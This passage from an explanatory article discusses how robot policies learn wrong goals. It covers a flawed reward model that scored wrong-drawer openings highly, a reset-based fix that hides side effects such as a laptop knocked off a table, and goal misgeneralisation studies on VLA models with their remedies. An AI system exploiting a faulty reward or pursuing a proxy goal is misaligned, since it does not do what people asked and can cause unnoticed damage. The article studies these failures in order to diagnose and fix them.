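The team's other fix needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, software returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, redraws the pictures and has Robometer score the new ones. If the robot opened the upper drawer by mistake, the new pictures show that drawer as it was at the start, so the attempt gets a low score. On the drawer task, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes stayed about the same.

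Training on the new scores raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, similar to training on the true measure. In the stacking placement where wrong stacks had reached 69%, they fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the repaired policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies, and succeeded about as often. Redrawing the pictures without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects.

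The method needs a simulator that can restore and redraw each scene, but the trained policy can run on a real robot. Someone also has to decide which objects the task involves. For example, an instruction to wipe up the spilled water doesn't mention the cloth, but putting the cloth back would make a proper wipe look wrong.

Resetting the other objects also hides side effects. If a robot dried the table but pushed the laptop onto the floor, the software would return the laptop to the table before scoring. In a mild example from the drawer results, the share of all attempts, successful or not, in which the robot pulled out the upper drawer rose by 4.7 points after training on the repaired reward. It rose by 5.0 points after training on the true measure, which also ignores the other drawers.

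Training on a stricter rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, cut the robot's successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had moved another drawer at least that far.

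## Robots that learn the wrong goal from correct demonstrations

A robot can learn the wrong goal even if every demonstration was correct and no reward model misjudged anything. Suppose that in every demonstration of "put the mug on the shelf", the mug stands to the left of the sink and a bowl stands to the right. A robot that learned to shelve the mug and one that learned to shelve whatever is on the left would make the same movements, so nobody could tell them apart until somebody moved the mug. If the robot then smoothly puts the bowl on the shelf, it has learned the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation.

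### Wrong goal, lack of skill or faulty reward

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, look for three things before they use the name:

- The system behaves well in training and badly in a new situation.
- It visibly keeps its skills in the new situation.
- There is some other task, and not a trivial one, at which it does about as well as possible.

The formal definition also requires the system to be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that it could learn to do the task there with only a little extra training. The network doesn't need to contain anything that represents a goal.

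A robot that reaches for the mug and drops it lacks skill, so it fails the second condition. The robots that learned to open the wrong drawer when Robometer scored them also fall outside the definition, because their training signal was wrong. An engineer needs to know which problem a robot has, since a lack of skill calls for more practice, a wrong training signal for a better reward, and goal misgeneralisation for different training scenes.

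Goal misgeneralisation can also do more damage than a lack of skill, because a skilled robot with the wrong goal will sweep all of the spilled water into the laptop.

### Coins, spheres and brake lights

In the best-known example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the team put the coin somewhere else, the character still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

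In another game, the team trained a network to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time, although its training had given it no reason to favour either colour or shape.

In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, and during training it could follow an expert that knew the order. The team then replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following and lost reward at sphere after sphere, although it could see its own score. It had learned to follow its partner, which during training had always meant visiting the spheres in the correct order.

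Both papers draw mainly on games and simulations, so they show that goal misgeneralisation can happen but provide little evidence of how often it happens in robots.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) had already described a related problem, causal confusion, in which a learner relies on something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them. Its example is a network that learns to drive from recordings in which the dashboard is visible. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light and ignore pedestrians. The same network learns to drive well when the dashboard is masked.

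Causal confusion can lead to goal misgeneralisation, but it can also leave a robot merely incompetent. For example, a car that brakes only once its brake light is on has failed to learn to drive, rather than learned to pursue another goal.

The usual check on an imitation policy, how well it predicts held-out demonstrations, can miss both. De Haan and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues' study of driving in a realistic video game. A network that also received the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one that didn't. But when the networks had to drive the car, the one given the past path got about half as far as the other and had nearly twice as many collisions. A network that accurately predicts hand movements in new videos of familiar kitchens could likewise perform poorly when it has to act.

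### Small changes to a familiar benchmark

Much of the recent evidence on VLAs comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which many developers report success rates. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that its test tasks repeat the training tasks with the objects shifted so slightly that the difference is hard to see. When they made larger changes, models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time failed every attempt at some tasks. On one group of tasks with the objects moved, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while two other VLAs, OpenVLA and π0, never did.

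They illustrate the failures with the instruction to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket:

- With a tin of alphabet soup in place of the bottle, the robot grasped the soup.
- With nothing there, it grasped the air where the bottle had been.
- With the instruction replaced by "xxx", it packed the salad dressing as usual.

All three tests suggest memorised behaviour, but none is a clear case of a wrong goal. The robot couldn't have done the intended task in the first two because there was no salad dressing, and the instruction in the third didn't ask for anything. A fourth test shows only a lack of skill. A robot could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when the instruction combined the two.

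In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven things, including the camera position, the lighting and the wording of the instruction, across 10,030 test tasks. Moving the camera cut the π0 model's success rate from 94% to 16%, and changing the arm's starting position cut it to 7%. Nothing suggests that the robot did some other task well in these tests, so they also show a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal.

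Rewording the instruction seemed to do less harm. To check whether the models had understood the new wording, the team removed the instruction altogether. The success rate of one model, OpenVLA-OFT, hardly changed on one of the four groups of tasks. When the team named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and in the runs they examined the robot still tended to go for the original object. The robot seems to have learned the wrong goal, though they don't report how often this happened.

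Newer models cope much better with most of these changes. The best standard model that Fei and colleagues tested succeeded on 70% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks, while *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%. But the changes still lower success rates. A model tested in *RoboSeed* (2026) succeeded 97% of the time on LIBERO and 80% on LIBERO-Plus.

### A new instruction in the same scene

To find out whether a robot is pursuing a goal other than the one it was given, researchers have to give it a task it could do and record what it does instead. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Vision Overrides Language* with 50 new instructions for familiar LIBERO scenes. Everything the robot needed was on the table, along with the object it had handled in training.

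| Model | Completed the instructed task | Completed the old training task |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |

These robots did learn the wrong goal, since they completed a whole task that nobody had asked for, and did so far more often than they completed the one in the instruction. Their goal seems to have been to do whatever people usually did in that scene, which confuses typical use with wanted use, as affordance models do.

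When the team removed the object used in the old training task from one group of 15 new tasks, average success across the three models doubled from 20% to 40%. The old object had therefore been drawing the robots away from tasks they could do. OpenVLA-OFT still reached only 14%, so some of its failures probably also reflect a lack of skill.

The team repeated the test with π0.5 on a real arm. For most scenes, they recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and one each of two others. In a scene with three identical white cups in a row, the robot had mostly been trained to pick up the middle one. It touched the correct cup in only 20% of trials when told to take the left one, and 30% when told to take the right.

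### A familiar object in a new place

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, then recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of the six VLAs they tested almost always closed it where the requested object had been. The sixth, π0.5, usually did the same but reached the right object in 42 of 200 attempts.

A second test showed that the models had learned two different rules. The team kept the scene the same but asked for a different object in it. Three of the models went to where the scene's original task had always begun, whatever the instruction. The π models mostly went to where the requested object had stood in the training scenes for that object. They used the instruction to choose a remembered place instead of finding the object on the table.

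π0.5 could apparently see the object it failed to reach. Inside the network, the object's name drew on the part of the image where the object now stood. The team then blocked each of the two routes by which the instruction influences the arm:

- One route runs through the image, where it helps to pick out the named object. With this route blocked, correct reaches fell from 29 to 0 in 200 attempts.
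- The other runs straight from the instruction to the action. With this one blocked, correct reaches rose from 29 to 64.

(The count starts at 29, not 42, because the team left out places that another training task had used.) In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the robot reached the object 199 times in 200. Remembering a place and finding an object lead to the same movement if nobody moves the object.

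π0.5's behaviour is goal misgeneralisation in most respects. The model had the skill and at least some of the perception that the task required, but it used that skill to reach for a different object. The evidence is weaker than in the changed-instruction tests in one way, because the team recorded where the gripper closed but not whether the robot went on to complete a task with the wrong object. For some objects, such as a bottle of barbecue sauce, the network showed little sign of connecting the name with the object, so those errors may have been failures of perception.

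In a further test, π0.5 reached every object that had moved less than 20 cm, but only 24% of those that had moved more than 30 cm. A test that moves objects only slightly could therefore miss the problem.

### Picking one object out of five

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) scored skill and choice of target separately. A simulated arm had to grasp whichever of five objects the instruction named. The researchers trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, with the objects confined to small regions of the table, then to larger regions, and finally placed anywhere. In another experiment, each object appeared in three of five small regions during training and in the other two during the test.

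| Where objects could appear | Grasped the named object | Grasped anything | Ended within 5 cm of the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions of 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Regions of 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| Regions of 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Anywhere | 2% | 12% | 4% |
| Three small regions per object, as in training | 44% | 57% | 100% |
| The two regions withheld for that object | 0% | 31% | 2% |

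Emukpere and colleagues conclude that the policies keep their grasping skill but no longer follow the instruction. The results with objects placed anywhere on the table don't support this well. The robot grasped nothing in 88% of attempts, and even with a single object on the table it succeeded only 15% of the time.

The withheld regions are a better case. The robot still grasped something in nearly a third of attempts, but it never ended up holding the object it had been told to grasp. These scores don't show where the hand went. If it went to one of the object's three old regions, the robot had learned a rule about places, but if it went to places with no pattern, there is no other goal to attribute to the robot and the third condition fails.

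### A towel that decides where the cup goes

The clearest result on a real robot comes from a test in which the instruction conflicts with the scene. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot to put a cup on the left or the right, as instructed. In every "left" demonstration, the cup was purple and a blue towel lay in the background. In every "right" demonstration, the cup was green and there was no towel. They then swapped the pairings, for example by asking for "right" with the purple cup and the towel in view.

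A version of SmolVLA built on an older VLM succeeded in every trial with the familiar pairs and in none of the crossed trials. In every crossed trial, it tried to grasp the cup with the arm that matched the cup and towel. Ordinary SmolVLA did the same in 27.5% of crossed trials and succeeded in 47.5%. The version with the older VLM had learned to choose the arm from the scenery, although the experiment used only one training run of each model.

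The comparison also shows that a low success rate isn't enough to identify a wrong goal. In a simulated version with two camera positions as the cue, π0 succeeded in none of the crossed trials and followed the cue in 99% of them. SmolVLA succeeded in only 10% but never followed the cue, so it was failing in some other way.

None of these studies trained robots on video of people, so the evidence for goal misgeneralisation from human video is indirect. Kareer and colleagues' robot reached competently for the wrong spice bottle, but it had learned only to name the next step from human video, and the part that moved the arm had learned from robot data. Still, a policy trained on human video learns by the same kind of imitation, and the regularities that mislead robots are common in people's homes.

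### Why correct demonstrations are not enough

*CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, since this works in every demonstration.

The other common cause is having one task per scene. Fang and colleagues describe a policy's choice as a product of two factors:

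P(action | scene, instruction) ∝ P(action | scene) × P(instruction | action, scene)

The probability that the robot takes an action depends on how likely that action is in the scene whatever the instruction, and on how well the instruction fits the action. Suppose people handled the mug in 95% of the demonstrations from one kitchen and the bowl in 5%. Someone then asks for the bowl, and the network rates that request as ten times as likely if the target is the bowl as if it is the mug. The robot goes for the bowl with probability 0.05 × 10 / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95), or 0.34. Raising that probability to 0.9 would require a factor of 171 instead of ten. If the demonstrations had been split evenly between the two objects, a factor of nine would be enough.

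More demonstrations of the same kind don't help, as Liu, Sima and colleagues point out in *PerturBot* (2026), because the shortcut and the intended rule lead to the same actions in all of them. This is partial identifiability again, except that here a few well-chosen examples would resolve it. Household video probably contains much of this repetition, since people keep their mugs in one cupboard and do the same few jobs at the same counter.

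The network, as well as the data, affects whether a robot learns the wrong goal. When several rules fit the demonstrations, what a network learns depends on which rule is easiest for it, and Gerigk and colleagues found that this varied between models trained on identical demonstrations. Visual cues pushed every model they analysed towards the shortcut in its early layers. The instruction corrected this in later layers in some models but hardly did in others. Neither size nor general ability predicted which models would be corrected. For example, SmolVLA was much smaller than π0 and much less prone to the shortcut.

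### Remedies and what they achieve

| Remedy | What the team measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied training scenes (Fei and colleagues) | Success across LIBERO-Plus | 67.9% | 79.5% |
| Two demonstrations of each neglected task (Fang and colleagues) | Success on four such tasks, real robot | 7.5% | 55% |
| Edited images, fuller captions and relabelled failures (Liu, Sima and colleagues) | Reaches diverted by an object near the wrist camera, real robot | 68% | 20% |
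| Making the visual cue unreliable (Gerigk and colleagues) | Crossed trials that followed the cue, real robot | 100% | 0% |
| Separating the two routes from instruction to action (Zhang, Li and colleagues) | Success with objects in swapped places | 16.6% | 40.8% |

**Varied scenes** work when they break the link that misled the robot. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Fei and colleagues added more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and most of the improvement was in handling new camera positions, where success rose by 37 points. They don't report whether the robot got better at switching to a different object. Variety isn't always enough. SmolVLA did no better with 100,000 demonstrations of randomly placed objects than with 10,000.

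**Counterfactual examples** show a different task in the same scene, so the robot can't work out what to do from the scene alone. Fang and colleagues raised success from 3 to 22 of 40 trials by adding only two such demonstrations per task, though adding one per task raised it only to 8. Someone filming people at home could collect these examples by asking them to do a second task at the same counter.

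Old recordings can also provide new examples. Liu, Sima and colleagues took segments of failed attempts and random movement and labelled each with what the robot actually did, such as moving an empty gripper to the left. They also edited distracting objects into the wrist camera's images and had a VLM write captions that singled out the right object. Together, these changes raised π0.5's success rate in 50 real trials from 42% to 84%. Adding random noise to the images or hiding parts of them, a common way to make policies more robust, raised it only to 44%.

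**Removing the visual cue** is easy if someone has recognised it, as with the dashboard light. Gerigk and colleagues propose task scrubbing for cues that nobody can mask. During training, a second network learns to predict the task from the visual features alone, and the policy's visual part learns to make that prediction harder. Because the visual features keep shifting, the instruction becomes the easiest way to identify the task. The method needs a task label for every demonstration, and the team tested it on only two tasks at a time. It was also unreliable with π0.5. In the simulated camera test, the policy from one of three training runs still followed the cue about 90% of the time, and average success on the familiar pairs fell from 66% to 45%.

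Two other methods leave the trained policy alone and change how it computes each action. Fang and colleagues compute one action with the instruction, *a*₁, and one without it, *a*₀, then exaggerate the difference:

*a* = *a*₀ + ω(*a*₁ − *a*₀)

With ω = 1.5, an instruction that would have moved the hand 10 cm to the left moves it 15 cm. In the version that trains a separate network to supply *a*₀, π0.5 completed the instructed task in 21.7% of the changed-instruction tests, up from 13.2%, and the old task in 36.2%, down from 60.9%.

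Zhang, Li and colleagues found that this can backfire when an object has moved, because the instruction also makes the robot remember the old place. With the simpler version, which drops the instruction to get *a*₀, correct reaches for a tin of soup fell from 21 to 5 in 50 attempts. Their method strengthens the instruction's effect through the image and suppresses its direct effect. Success on the original tasks fell only slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%, but the method can't help with objects whose names the network doesn't connect to the image.

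### A swap test for one kitchen

An engineer can look for these problems in an afternoon with two objects. Suppose the robot that learned to shelve the mug from the left of the sink has also learned to shelve the bowl, but only in other kitchens, where the bowl was always on the right. At least four rules fit its training in this kitchen, and the engineer can distinguish them with two swaps. The table shows what a robot following each rule would pick up.

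| Test | The named object | Whatever is on the left | Whatever is in the named object's usual place | Always the mug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual positions, "mug" | Mug | Mug | Mug | Mug |
| Swapped positions, "mug" | Mug | Bowl | Bowl | Mug |
| Usual positions, "bowl" | Bowl | Mug | Bowl | Mug |
| Swapped positions, "bowl" | Bowl | Bowl | Mug | Mug |

The two tests that each change one thing are enough to tell these four rules apart, but the engineer needs both. A robot that always takes the mug would pass the test that swaps only the positions, and a robot that relies on where bowls usually are would pass the test that changes only the instruction. The test with nothing changed checks that the robot can still do the familiar job, and the test with both changed may expose a rule that isn't in the table. The two objects should be more than 30 cm apart, since the robot may correct for smaller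 moves even if it hasn't learned which object to take.

In a fifth test, the engineer adds a lookalike, such as a green mug beside the usual blue one, and tells the robot to shelve the blue mug. The engineer should run the test with the blue mug in both positions, because a robot that ignores colour will still choose correctly about half the time.

For every attempt, someone records which object the robot touched first and whether it got that object onto the shelf. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, give a formula for combining the two:

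P(success) = P(reaches the right object) × P(success | reaches the right object)

Suppose two robots each attempt the swapped-positions test 20 times, with the instruction to shelve the mug:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Touched the mug first | 6 | 18 |
| Then shelved the mug | 5 | 5 |
| Touched the bowl first | 12 | 1 |
| Then shelved the bowl | 11 | 0 |
| Touched neither | 2 | 1 |

Robots A and B both succeed at shelving the mug 25% of the time. Robot A chooses the right object in only 30% of attempts but shelves what it touches in 16 of 18 cases, so it has learned the wrong goal and needs demonstrations with the mug in other places. Robot B chooses the right object in 90% of attempts but shelves the mug in only 28% of those. It needs practice at handling mugs, and more demonstrations filmed in a rearranged kitchen would help it little.

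Twenty attempts are enough to tell these two robots apart, but not to measure precisely how often either one goes for the bowl. A robot that goes for it in 12 of 20 attempts might do so from about 39% to 78% of the time in the long run.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also show that a robot like A may need no new skill. When they changed one element of a LIBERO task at a time, such as the object or its destination, π0.5's success rate fell from 94% to 39%. They then had separate software locate the right object and move the gripper close to it before handing control back to the unchanged policy. Across the models and tasks they tested, this raised success rates by up to 57 percentage points in simulation and 75 on a real arm.
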